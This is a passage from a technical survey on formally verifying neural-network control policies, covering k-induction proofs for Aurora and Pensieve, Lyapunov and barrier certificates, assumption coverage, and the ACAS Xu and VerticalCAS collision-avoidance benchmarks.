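The original whiRL's search for cycles that violate Aurora's packet loss property ran out of time at k = 9. whiRL 2.0 proved the property for all infinite runs with k = 5, in about 4.5 hours. No five consecutive states without a rate reduction exist, so the earlier search had spent hours on a harder problem, looking for longer cycles that could not exist.

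Amir and colleagues also proved a liveness property for excellent network conditions, using k = 2, and the proof took a few seconds. They describe the property as Aurora eventually raising its rate, but Eliyahu and colleagues had already found a violation of a property with that description. The proof presumably concerns the weaker property that whiRL had left open, which is that Aurora does not keep its rate unchanged forever.

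For Pensieve, k = 1 was enough to prove that the policy reduces the video resolution when downloads are slow. The proof took about 20 minutes, and it assumes that each four-second chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell et al., 2024) applies k-induction to spacecraft docking. Because the distance to the target does not shrink at every step, the chosen property requires only that, after k steps, either the distance |x| + |y| or the speed |ẋ| + |ẏ| has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε. A spacecraft that never came closer would have to lose speed again and again, which is impossible once its speed is near zero.

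The proof covers positions up to 25 metres from the target in each coordinate and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. It succeeded after this box was divided into 71 regions, with k between 1 and 12. Regions took just over three minutes on average, and the slowest took 72 minutes. Those close to the target were the hardest to verify.

This result does not prove that the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues would also have to show that it keeps getting closer once it moves towards the target, which they left for later work. The argument also applies the property repeatedly, so the spacecraft must stay in the box, which the property does not ensure.

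The policy also had to change. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k. Mandal and colleagues replaced it with a network that had two layers of 20 neurons and was trained with a reward that favoured a direct approach.

Attempts to use reachability methods on the same problem failed. One attempt divided the states into cells and built a graph of which cells could lead to which others. A proof needed this graph to have no cycles, but cycles kept appearing, and they grew longer as the cells became smaller.

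### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns every state a number that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the equilibrium x*, the state in which the system should settle, and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the system moves. In their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues give the condition for discrete steps as

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

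Here g(x) is the next state of the closed loop and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its initial value, so it approaches zero and the state approaches x*. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges to x*, and the proof certifies part of that region.

The verifier checks a single step and never passes a computed set on to the next one, so the wrapping effect does not arise. In the rotating system, for instance, the sum of the squared coordinates never changes. This one fact makes every disc around the centre an invariant. (It does not prove convergence, and the rotating states indeed never converge.)

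Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as inputs, so it checks the condition over a box 𝓑 around x*. Even if V decreases from every state in the box, the guarantee does not cover the whole box, because a step can lower V and still leave the box. For example, if V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂² and both coordinates of the box range from −1 to 1, a step from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.5, 0) lowers V from 81.81 to 2.25 but ends outside the box, where the condition was not checked.

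The level set V < 1 is a thin ellipse inside the box, and a state cannot leave it while V is falling. The guarantee covers this ellipse, which takes up about 8% of the box.

Requiring V to fall over the entire box would also be too strict, since some corners may lie outside the region of attraction. The tutorial therefore asks the verifier to prove, for every x in 𝓑,

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\,\big)$$

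States where V is at least ρ pass automatically. From any other state in the box, the next state is also in the box and has V < ρ, so the part of the box where V < ρ is invariant. Raising ρ covers more states but makes the proof harder.

The equilibrium x* needs separate treatment because V and its rate of decrease are both zero there and tiny nearby. Even a very small error in the computed bounds leaves the sign undecided. Splitting the box does not help, because one piece always contains x*.

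For continuous time, the tutorial uses two levels c₁ < c₂ and checks that V decreases wherever its value is between them. If the larger level set touches the edge of the box, the motion there must not point out of the box. Every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This guarantees that the state gets close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it.

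*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closes this gap for a system with three state variables, in which a controller holds an iron ball at a fixed height. dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, proves the Lyapunov conditions outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Inside the neighbourhood, the study approximates the closed loop by a linear system. The largest real part of that system's eigenvalues is negative (−7.48), so small deviations die out. Numerical analysis suggests that the true region of attraction is larger than the certified one.

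### Training a policy together with its certificate

A Lyapunov function V is hard to find for an existing neural policy, so many methods train V and the policy together. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out that choosing the training states is a major difficulty. For a cart-pole, the region of attraction they found fills less than 1% of the training domain, so almost all random samples would fall outside it.

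The first stage draws states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. It also enlarges the training box to include the farthest points that converging runs reach. The second stage searches for states where V does not decrease and retrains on them, and alpha-beta-CROWN performs the final check.

The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. The large ratios are partly due to how small the earlier regions were, as the cart-pole figure suggests. For the systems that the team could formally verify, the check ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal.

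A suitable network design can further reduce the verification work. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds V to be positive away from the equilibrium whatever the network's weights, so fewer conditions need to be verified. The method then extends the certified region beyond the training domain without retraining. The paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

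### Barrier functions and disturbances

Safety alone does not require convergence. A barrier function h describes a safe set as the states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a continuous-time system, the condition in the tutorial by Li and colleagues is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \ge -\alpha\,h(x) \quad\text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes along a run, and α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h can fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as the state nears the edge. At the edge h cannot fall at all, so the state cannot cross it. The safe set must again fit inside the box the verifier checks.

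Mandal and colleagues describe a certificate that proves safety and arrival at once. For levels α > β ≥ γ and a constant ε > 0, its conditions are:

- V is at least γ everywhere.
- V is at most β in the initial set.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, each step from a state with V ≤ β lowers V by at least ε.

The certificate's value starts at or below β and can only fall until the run reaches the goal, so the run never reaches the level of the unsafe states. The value also cannot fall below γ, so the run must reach the goal within roughly (β − γ)/ε steps. The guarantee therefore includes a deadline, although the verifier never unrolls the closed loop that far. Mandal and colleagues got their most complete docking results with such certificates, proving both safety and liveness for a policy they had trained jointly with its certificate. The check still required an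 upper bound on the unsafe states and a proof that the spacecraft cannot get beyond it.

Disturbances add a term to the Lyapunov condition. Suppose that a disturbance can raise V by at most ν in one step:

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) + \nu$$

At the edge of the invariant, where V = ρ, the policy lowers V by κρ and the disturbance raises it by at most ν, so the state stays inside if ν ≤ κρ. Stronger disturbances therefore require a larger ρ, but the box limits how large ρ can be. If the disturbance is too strong, the method cannot provide an invariant.

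### Temporal specifications and undecidability

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends unbounded verification to all of linear temporal logic, a language for stating requirements. Like signal temporal logic, it has the operators "always" and "eventually", but it measures time in steps. The framework allows several agents, policies with internal memory, and an environment that can respond in more than one way.

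The tool uses a different technique for each type of requirement. It can prove an "eventually" requirement by showing that the event happens within some number of steps, so a bounded proof can establish an unbounded property. To refute an "eventually" requirement, it searches for a cycle, as whiRL does. An "always" requirement needs an invariant, and the tool searches for one from two directions.

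One search finds the minimal invariant by starting from the initial set and adding reachable states until no new ones appear, as in the method of Bacci and colleagues. The other starts from all states and repeatedly computes where the system can be one step later. The resulting sets shrink, and once every remaining state meets the requirement, the system meets it at all later steps. Only the first few steps from the initial set still need checking.

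Hosseini and colleagues report that one cart-pole policy, with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, keeps the pole and cart within limits forever from a central, upright start. The tool took 5 to 12 seconds for each of four angle limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees. For three of them, it found the invariant by searching from all states, after a single step. But the stated range of angles extends to 24 degrees, and a pole at rest there cannot be within 4.5 degrees of upright one short step later. The result probably depends on some detail of the simplified model, so it is weak evidence about the ordinary cart-pole.

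The unbounded tests also involved only one agent each. In the multi-agent test, two or four agents had to reach landmarks within deadlines of at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

Hosseini and colleagues also proved that, for the systems they consider, verification against unbounded formulas is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can reach the right answer for every system. Verification of the same systems against bounded formulas is decidable, so an algorithm can always reach the right answer given enough time. Amir and colleagues note that finding a useful invariant is also undecidable in general.

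Undecidability is a stronger obstacle than NP-completeness, where an exhaustive search can take very long but does finish. If a tool has searched for an invariant for a week without finding one, it may be about to succeed, or no invariant may exist. Proofs are still possible for particular systems, such as Aurora and the cruise control, but undecidability rules out a general tool that could replace bounded verification everywhere.

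### What stays bounded

These methods remove the horizon T from the general formula for a closed-loop guarantee but keep the initial set, the environment model and the disturbance bounds.

The available tools partly limit the region. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) distinguishes local Lyapunov functions from global ones, which satisfy the conditions in the whole state space and so cover every starting state. For many machines, though, no global function exists. Suppose the next state is 2x + u and the actuator can only supply u between −1 and 1. From any x above 1, the next state is at least 2x − 1, which is greater than x. No policy can bring the state back from there, so no stability proof can cover starting states above 1.

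The model matters more as the horizon grows, because it has to stay accurate for as long as the guarantee lasts. Bacci and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time behind a lead car that never changes speed, while the competition's five-second proof covers a lead car that brakes. Neither result implies the other, and the five-second proof may well be more useful to a driver.

Bounds on disturbances also have to hold forever. As with random faults, even a rare violation becomes likely if the system runs long enough. If the state is still inside the invariant after a violation, the guarantee starts again from there, but if the disturbance has pushed the state out, the proof no longer applies.

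## How the choice of bounds decides what a guarantee says about deployment

An engineer who relies on a verified policy in a real machine makes an inference from two premises:

1. Every run that satisfies the assumptions has the proved property.
2. Every run of the deployed machine satisfies the assumptions.

Verification shows that every run within its assumptions has the specified property. If every run of the deployed machine stays within those assumptions, then every deployed run has the property too. But whether they do depends on the roads, networks or airspace where the machine operates, and no computation on the policy can establish that. The guarantee also covers only the property as specified, which may differ from what users mean by "safe".

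For the cruise control benchmark, the claim about deployed runs is false, because it would require the car to only ever follow a lead car that starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and then brakes at 2 m/s². Most such claims do not hold for every run, so it is more useful to ask how often they hold.

### Assumption coverage

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, uses the term assumption coverage for the likelihood that an assumption holds in reality. Powell introduced the idea in 1992, for computer systems that must keep working when some of their components fail. For a verified policy, it is the probability c that a deployed run satisfies all the assumptions of the proof. If A stands for "the run satisfies the assumptions", the probability of an unsafe run has two parts:

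$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid A)\cdot c \;+\; \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{not } A)\cdot (1-c)$$

The proof makes the first part zero. It gives no information about runs outside the assumptions, so in the worst case they are all unsafe. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) \le 1-c$$

This bound is weak unless the coverage is very high. An hour of driving contains 720 five-second periods. If 99% of them satisfied the cruise control assumptions, about seven periods per hour would still fall outside the proof. To bound the risk at one in a million runs, the coverage has to be at least 99.9999%.

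The real risk can be far below 1 − c, because many runs outside the assumptions end safely. But showing this requires separate evidence about those runs, such as test results.

Powell writes the same relation in terms of success:

$$\Pr(\text{property}) = \Pr(\text{property} \mid X)\cdot \Pr(X) + \varepsilon$$

Here X is the set of assumptions, and ε is the probability that a run breaks them and has the property anyway. Powell describes coverage as an upper bound on dependability, whereas in the derivation above c is a lower bound on the probability of a safe run. The descriptions differ in how they treat ε. Because ε is zero or more, the true probability of a safe run is at least c. But a designer without evidence about runs that break the assumptions cannot count on any of them being safe, so c is the highest probability the designer can justify from the proof.

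A guarantee applies only when all the assumptions of its specification hold at once. If a policy has 30 inputs and each stays within its bounds in 99% of runs, independently of the others, all 30 do so in only about 74% of runs. The share of runs that meet every assumption also falls as the horizon grows. To calculate the probability that no message arrives late, Powell raises the probability that a single message is on time to the power of the number of messages.

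Engineers have estimated such probabilities for other kinds of systems with proved guarantees. *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees* (Latronico, Miner and Koopman, 2004) examines a service through which the units of a fault-tolerant computer agree on which of them are working. The proof assumes a maximum number of faults. Latronico and colleagues modelled 12,600 possible configurations to find the probability that this assumption fails within an hour. The studies of learned policies described so far give no comparable figure.

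### Three ways a proof fails on wide bounds

If a property holds on a box, it also holds on every smaller box inside it. Widening the box can therefore turn a true property into a false one, but never the reverse. A wider box is also at least as likely to contain the inputs the policy receives in deployment.

Katz and colleagues ran a test on one of the ACAS Xu networks that shows both the cost of wider bounds and the risk that the property fails. They chose five input points and asked whether the network gives the same advisory throughout a box around each point, where every input may differ from the point by at most δ. Two of the points gave these results:

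| δ | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Proved, 6 s | Proved, 57 s |
| 0.025 | Proved, 221 s | Proved, 609 s |
| 0.05 | Proved, 1,331 s | Counterexample, 24 s |
| 0.075 | Proved, 4,344 s | Counterexample, 239 s |
| 0.1 | Proved, 14,560 s | Counterexample, 135 s |

At point A the property still holds over a box ten times as wide, but proving it takes about 2,400 times as long. At point B the property is false for the wider boxes, so no amount of computing time would prove it.

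When a proof fails on a wide box, there are three possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

**The verifier is too imprecise.** The policy satisfies the property, but the verifier returns "unknown" or times out. The policy doesn't need to change, and splitting the box or using a tighter method can help, as it did for the double pendulum in the 2026 competition.

If the policy is unsafe in part of the box, the designer can retrain it, override it there, or keep the machine out of that region. Longer training may not be enough. Eliyahu and colleagues checked their Aurora properties after each of seven training episodes and found that those the final policy satisfied already held after the first episode, while the others never held. They suspect that the reward function penalised some kinds of bad behaviour heavily and others too little.

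An override needs to be part of the verified system. Eliyahu and colleagues also examined DeepRM, a policy that assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs, and found inputs for which it tried to start a job when no resources were free. They point out that some of the systems they studied already have rules that catch bad outputs from the network. A developer can add such rules to the condition T, which describes the possible steps of the closed loop, so that the verifier checks the policy together with its safeguards.

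A counterexample may be impossible in deployment because the input box contains combinations of values that the real system never produces. Adding a constraint that excludes these combinations removes the counterexample without reducing the guarantee's coverage of deployed runs.

Replaying a counterexample in a simulator helps separate these cases. If the simulated run is safe, the verifier or its model was too coarse. If it is unsafe, someone who knows the application still has to decide whether the starting state can occur. If an engineer wrongly excludes that state as impossible, the resulting proof will be valid but the machine will still be unsafe.

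More permissive assumptions can also make a system less reliable. Powell compares two designs for a computer that must survive one faulty unit. Two units are enough if a faulty unit always stops, but the design needs four if it may produce arbitrary wrong output. With four units, a double failure is more likely. Powell assumes that each unit fails once in five years on average and that a mission lasts ten hours. With these figures, the four-unit system has a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The two-unit system's failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁸ if every faulty unit stops, but rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ if one in a hundred does not. The two-unit system, which relies on the narrower assumption, is therefore more reliable only if more than about 99.94% of faulty units stop.

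Designers of learned policies can face the same choice. If a cruise control has to be safe however hard the lead car brakes, it needs to keep a longer gap, even in ordinary traffic, where braking is usually moderate.

### Impossible combinations in a box

A box gives each variable its own range, so it includes every combination of values within those ranges, including any that cannot occur. For example, Pensieve, the video streaming policy, receives both the download time and the throughput (the rate at which the data arrived) for each recent chunk of video. The product of these two numbers is the size of the chunk, so they are not independent.

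Suppose an 8-megabit chunk takes between 1 and 8 seconds to download. The throughput is then between 1 and 8 megabits per second. The possible pairs form a curve, from 1 second at 8 megabits per second to 8 seconds at 1 megabit per second. The box also contains the pair of 8 seconds and 8 megabits per second, which would require a 64-megabit chunk. If Pensieve behaves badly at that corner, the verifier reports a counterexample that no viewer could experience.

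The exact constraint multiplies two variables, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore chose queries in which one of the linked inputs had a fixed value. This makes the product linear, but the proof covers only that value. They recommend that designers avoid giving a policy redundant inputs.

Another option is to enclose the curve between straight lines. In the example, the sum of the two numbers is always between 5.65 and 9. Adding these two linear constraints removes almost two thirds of the box, including the corner at 8 and 8, and keeps every possible pair. This requires a verifier that accepts linear input constraints, not only boxes.

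### Where the bounds come from

Some bounds are physical or follow from a definition. One of Aurora's inputs is the latency ratio, the average packet delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far. Amir and colleagues note that this ratio can never be below 1, so a lower bound of 1 excludes no value that can occur in deployment.

Other bounds come from the training data. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran set the operating range to the ranges on which the networks had been trained: distances up to 60,760 feet, speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder. These ranges may be too narrow for the task. In one counterexample, an intruder closes on a slow aircraft at about 1,170 feet per second. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft turns for almost a minute, but it still ends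 up in a near collision. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably require new training.

The edges of an input range can also cause problems. ACAS Xu receives the direction of the intruder as an angle between −π and π. Both ends of this range mean straight behind the aircraft, but the network receives them as the two values farthest apart. In another counterexample, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft a few seconds before the near collision, and the advisory jumps from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the input angle a likely cause.

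Experts choose many of the remaining bounds by judgement, and others depend on what the tools can handle. In the 2026 competition, developers shrank the boxes for the quadrotor, the spacecraft and CartPole until their tools could finish the proof. They did not base the smaller sizes on anything about drones or spacecraft, so there is no reason to expect the boxes to have high coverage.

A search can also find the bounds. Amir and colleagues used binary search to find how severe packet loss must be before Aurora is certain to lower its sending rate. They fixed an upper limit for the loss and repeatedly halved the interval in which the lower limit could lie, calling the verifier each time. The search found the approximate threshold in a few seconds.

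They repeated this for several versions of Aurora that they had trained on the same data to similar rewards. In some versions, the property failed only when the loss had fluctuated strongly, with the highest recent value at least twice the lowest. In others, failure depended on the absolute level of the loss. A range that is safe for one policy may therefore be unsafe for another that performed equally well in training, so a developer has to search again after every retraining.

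### The constants in the Aurora and Pensieve properties

Eliyahu and colleagues describe their Aurora properties in everyday terms, such as "excellent network conditions" and "high packet loss". The verifier needs numbers instead. The formal conditions apply to Aurora's three statistics in each of the ten most recent periods:

| Statistic | "Excellent conditions" | "High packet loss" |
|---|---|---|
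| Latency gradient (how fast the delay is changing) | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Latency ratio | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets received) | Exactly 1 | At least 2 |

On a connection with a minimum delay of 50 milliseconds, a latency ratio of 1.01 corresponds to 50.5 milliseconds, so conditions count as excellent only if the average delay stays within half a millisecond of the minimum in all ten periods and no packets are lost. Users would probably call many connections excellent that fail this test. The property for high packet loss uses a sending ratio of 2, which means that half the packets are lost. It does not apply to a connection that loses 30% of its packets, because the ratio there is about 1.43.

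The range for the latency ratio also limits the packet loss properties to networks with very short queues, a restriction that Eliyahu and colleagues state. When a connection is overloaded, data usually waits in a queue, which raises the delay, but if the queue is very short, packets can be lost without extra delay. On a connection with long queues, the delay would push the latency ratio outside the range of 1.00 to 1.01, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

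Eliyahu and colleagues call the choice of these constants "fairly ad hoc" and suggest computing the input restrictions under which a property holds instead of guessing them. The search by Amir and colleagues is a step toward this.

In practice, the later proofs for infinite runs guarantee less than "forever" suggests, but they are also more useful because they can apply to short stretches of a run. The packet loss proof by Amir and colleagues concerns five consecutive states, which span 14 periods because each state shares nine of its ten periods with the next. If all 14 periods meet the proof's conditions, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in its last five decisions, even if the conditions don't hold at other times. But if each period had a 90% chance of meeting the conditions, independently of the others, only 23% of 14-period stretches would qualify.

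What a guarantee covers also depends on its condition on the output. One property requires Aurora not to keep its sending rate unchanged under excellent conditions. A state fails the formal version only if the network's output is exactly zero, so an adjustment too small to notice would satisfy it. The formal version also applies to the network's output, not the actual sending rate. In the counterexample to a stricter property, Aurora keeps outputting rate decreases on a perfect connection after the rate has reached its minimum. The actual rate no longer changes, but this behaviour still satisfies the first property because the output is negative.

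The Pensieve proof covers downloads that take between 4 and 15 seconds each. The lower limit follows from the property being proved, which concerns downloads that are slower than playback. The upper limit is a judgement that Amir and colleagues describe as realistic. A phone in a railway tunnel might need 20 seconds to download a chunk, and the proof does not cover how Pensieve reacts to that delay, although a low resolution matters most on such a slow connection.

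A system can still return often to states within a very narrow bound, so the bound's width is a poor substitute for an estimate of how often the system is inside it. In the original version of this Pensieve property, Eliyahu and colleagues required the buffer to hold exactly four seconds of video. On a slow connection, the buffer keeps returning to this value. If it holds one four-second chunk and the next takes more than four seconds to arrive, the viewer watches the stored chunk to the end and waits. When the new chunk arrives, the buffer again holds exactly four seconds.

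### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot once per second how to climb or descend. In the competition's version, as Sasaki and colleagues describe it, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending towards it at exactly 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at the end of each of the next ten seconds.

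The pilot has some freedom in how to respond. After an ordinary advisory to climb, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The property should hold for every choice. Ten steps with three choices each allow up to 59,049 sequences, which some tools cannot handle efficiently. The organisers therefore let teams assume either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

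CORA reached these verdicts:

| Initial descent rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Falsified |
| 25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

CROWN-Reach gave the same verdicts in all eight cases, and JuliaReach did so in the four with middle acceleration, the only ones it was run on. Every verdict took less than half a second, so the problem was computationally easy. At 22.5 feet per second, whether the policy counts as safe depends entirely on an assumption about the pilot.

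In some of the falsified cases, no advisory could have satisfied the property. At a descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, this is true of every starting position. Even if the aircraft immediately accelerates upwards at g/3, the most that the benchmark allows, it is at most 97.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. At 25.5 feet per second, it is true only of the lowest starting positions. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, for example, can be at most 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. Retraining the networks cannot change these verdicts. An engineer would have to show that earlier advisories keep the aircraft out of such states, or accept a smaller vertical distance.

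At 22.5 feet per second with the least helpful pilot, the failure is due to the policy, because a better one could have passed. According to the benchmark's equations, the aircraft stays at least 101 feet above the intruder if it receives an ordinary climb advisory and, one second later, a strengthened one requiring an acceleration of g/3.

The proved cases are also narrower than they appear. They cover only two exact descent rates and no values between them. Choosing the worst acceleration at each step does not necessarily produce the worst sequence, because a different acceleration now may lead the system to a different advisory later. The benchmark starts 25 seconds before the two aircraft meet horizontally but checks only the first ten seconds, so the proof ends 15 seconds before they pass each other. The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet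 and a vertical distance below 100 feet, so a collision would be possible only around the time they pass, which the proof does not cover.

### ACAS Xu

The properties that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 each concern one call to a network, usually in a small part of the operating range. The first property is that the score for "clear of conflict", the output that orders no turn, stays below a fixed value under certain conditions. The intruder must be more than about 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. These conditions cover about 0.02% of the operating range by volume. Reluplex proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks, in 2.7 hours per network on average, and timed out on the other four.

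Even a counterexample to such a property may not matter, because the property may be stricter than the application requires. For example, another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option in similar situations. It failed for 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

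Katz and colleagues concluded that their results showed much potential for verifying real-world networks, but they noted that it still had to be verified that following the advisories prevents collisions. Bak and Tran examined this question in 2022 and found the near collisions described earlier, even under favourable assumptions. The 2017 proofs remain correct, but they concern a different property. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on verifying image-processing networks, still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign of promise for real-world networks when it describes the Reluplex method.

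After the full proof failed, Bak and Tran looked for narrower bounds on which they could prove safety. They modified the system to round positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before calling a network, which leaves a finite number of inputs to check. In about 32 minutes, they proved that the modified system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found a near collision in the original system at speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

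The proof covers speeds of about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so it doesn't cover an unmanned aircraft that never flies that fast. It also applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, not to the original networks. A manufacturer could deploy that version, though it usually performs slightly worse.

Narrower bounds would have hidden the problem. An earlier study of a simpler system had fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second. When Bak and Tran used those speeds for the rounded ACAS Xu, the proof succeeded in about a minute, even though the same networks steer aircraft into near collisions at other speeds.

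The simulations also show how loose the bound 1 − c can be. Bak and Tran drew the speeds evenly from the whole operating range, so the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 feet per second or more in about 18% of encounters. Even if the proof applied to the original networks, it would show only that the risk is at most 82%. In the simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near collision. The simulations give a far better estimate of the average risk under this distribution of encounters.

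### What better tools would change

The trade-off between provable and useful bounds is partly a result of weak tools. A perfect verifier would never return "unknown", so nobody would have to shrink a box to 1% of its width to finish a proof. If it also handled nonlinear constraints, developers could describe linked inputs exactly and would see fewer impossible counterexamples. It could also check every sequence of pilot responses in VerticalCAS.

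A better verifier would not make a false property true. ACAS Xu is unsafe over its full operating range, and a perfect verifier would report that. In the 2026 competition, a better tool could give a new verdict only on the two unsettled problems, spacecraft docking and CartPole. However, the organisers had chosen fairly small boxes, and on wider ones verifier imprecision would cause more of the failures.

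A perfect verifier could also compute every starting state from which a given policy is safe, which would be the largest initial set that any proof for that policy could cover. Extending this set would require a different policy or a change to the machine, such as better brakes or a longer sensor range. In some states, such as the steepest descent in VerticalCAS, no policy would help.

Finding out how often the deployed system is inside that set would still require data from operation. That frequency can also change while the policy and its proof stay the same. The benchmark's cruise control may meet its assumptions occasionally on a quiet motorway, but almost never in a town.

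## Errors in the environment model, the sensors and the arithmetic

A car can start inside the input box of a proof and still behave in ways that the proof excludes. The cruise control guarantee also assumes that both cars move exactly as the equations in the model describe, that the radar measures distances without error, and that the computer running the policy never rounds a number. No real car fully meets these assumptions. A proof can still apply if it accounts for the errors, but this requires a bound on each of them.

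### Disturbance bounds as a stand-in for model error

Engineers usually allow for an imperfect model by adding a disturbance to it. Suppose the model predicts the next state f̂(x, u) for state x and action u, and the prediction is never wrong by more than w in the region of interest. Every real run is then also a run of

$$x_{t+1} = \hat f(x_t, u_t) + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le w$$

for some sequence of disturbances d. A proof that covers all such sequences covers the real system, even if nobody knows its exact equations.

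One example is the drag term that made Tran and colleagues' network fail in the cruise control problem. It adds −0.0001v² to the rate of change of acceleration, which is between −0.104 and 0 at speeds up to 32.2 m/s. A linear model with a disturbance in this range includes all the runs with drag, including those that fail, so no sound verifier could have proved the property for that model. An engineer who knew only the rough size of the missing force could have found the problem this way.

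The disturbance also enlarges the reachable set at every step. Take a closed loop with one state variable, in which deviations from zero grow by a factor a per step:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + d_t$$

If x lies between −r and r, the next state lies between −(ar + w) and ar + w. Starting from r₀, the half-width after t steps is

$$r_t = a^t r_0 + w\,\frac{a^t - 1}{a - 1}$$

or r₀ + wt if a = 1. Suppose that x starts within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 1. A proof then lasts for the following number of steps:

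| Error bound w | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 47 |
| 0.01 | Unlimited | 90 | 28 |
| 0.05 | Unlimited | 18 | 12 |
| 0.1 | Unlimited | 9 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 16 | 7 | 6 |

With a = 0.9, the loop damps old errors while new ones arrive, and the half-width approaches w/(1 − a). This limit stays within the allowed range if w is at most 0.1. If the measured model error is 0.12, the guarantee covers only 16 steps instead of an unlimited number.

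The relevant growth factor is the one in the verifier's computation, which the wrapping effect and similar losses of precision can make larger than the true growth factor. A tool that computes tighter sets can therefore tolerate a larger model error.

A disturbance bound is often more pessimistic than the real error. If the model has the wrong mass for the car, the error has the same cause at every step, but the bound also allows errors that change from step to step in the worst possible way. A modeller can avoid this by treating the mass as an extra state variable with an unknown but constant value within a range, though this gives the verifier one more dimension to split.

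The value of w has to come from outside the proof. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out that a worst-case bound may require strong assumptions. They note that earlier work on vision-based controllers used a noise bound chosen by hand, which in their view rules out a formal safety guarantee.

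### Learned models of the dynamics

When engineers have no good equations for a machine, they can train a neural network on recorded runs to predict its next state. A verifier can bound this network's output in the same way as a policy's, but the resulting proof is about the learned model. Applying the proof to the machine requires a bound on the prediction error that holds between the recorded points as well as at them.

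Such a bound is possible if neither the machine nor the network responds too sharply to small changes. Suppose that changing the state and action by some amount changes the machine's next state by at most L times that amount, and the network's prediction by at most L̂ times. If the prediction error is at most e at every recorded point, and every point in the region is within δ of a recorded one, then

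$$w \le e + (L + \hat L)\,\delta$$

With e = 0.001, L = L̂ = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.041. Nearly all of it comes from the gaps between recordings, so a more accurate network would hardly lower it. With d state and action variables, halving the gaps takes about 2ᵈ times as many recordings, or 32 times as many when d = 5.

The constant L describes the machine, so analysing the network cannot establish it. It may also be very large in the situations that matter, such as when a tyre loses its grip.

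Geng and colleagues describe a further group of methods that estimate reachable sets directly from sampled runs, without a model, and that work for systems with unknown dynamics. Geng and colleagues prefer to use a physical model when one is known, because it gives tighter sets.

### Why pixel intervals do not describe a scene

Bounds on a distance or a speed have a plain meaning, but it is much harder to say which camera images a policy might receive. An interval for each pixel describes one image with an independent error in every pixel. That is a reasonable model of sensor noise, but fog changes all the pixels together. In a simple model, fog of density λ and brightness g turns a pixel value p into

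$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda g$$

The foggy versions of an image therefore differ only in λ and form a line in the space of all images. If g = 0.5 and λ reaches 0.6, black pixels (0) rise to 0.3 and white pixels (1) fall to 0.7.

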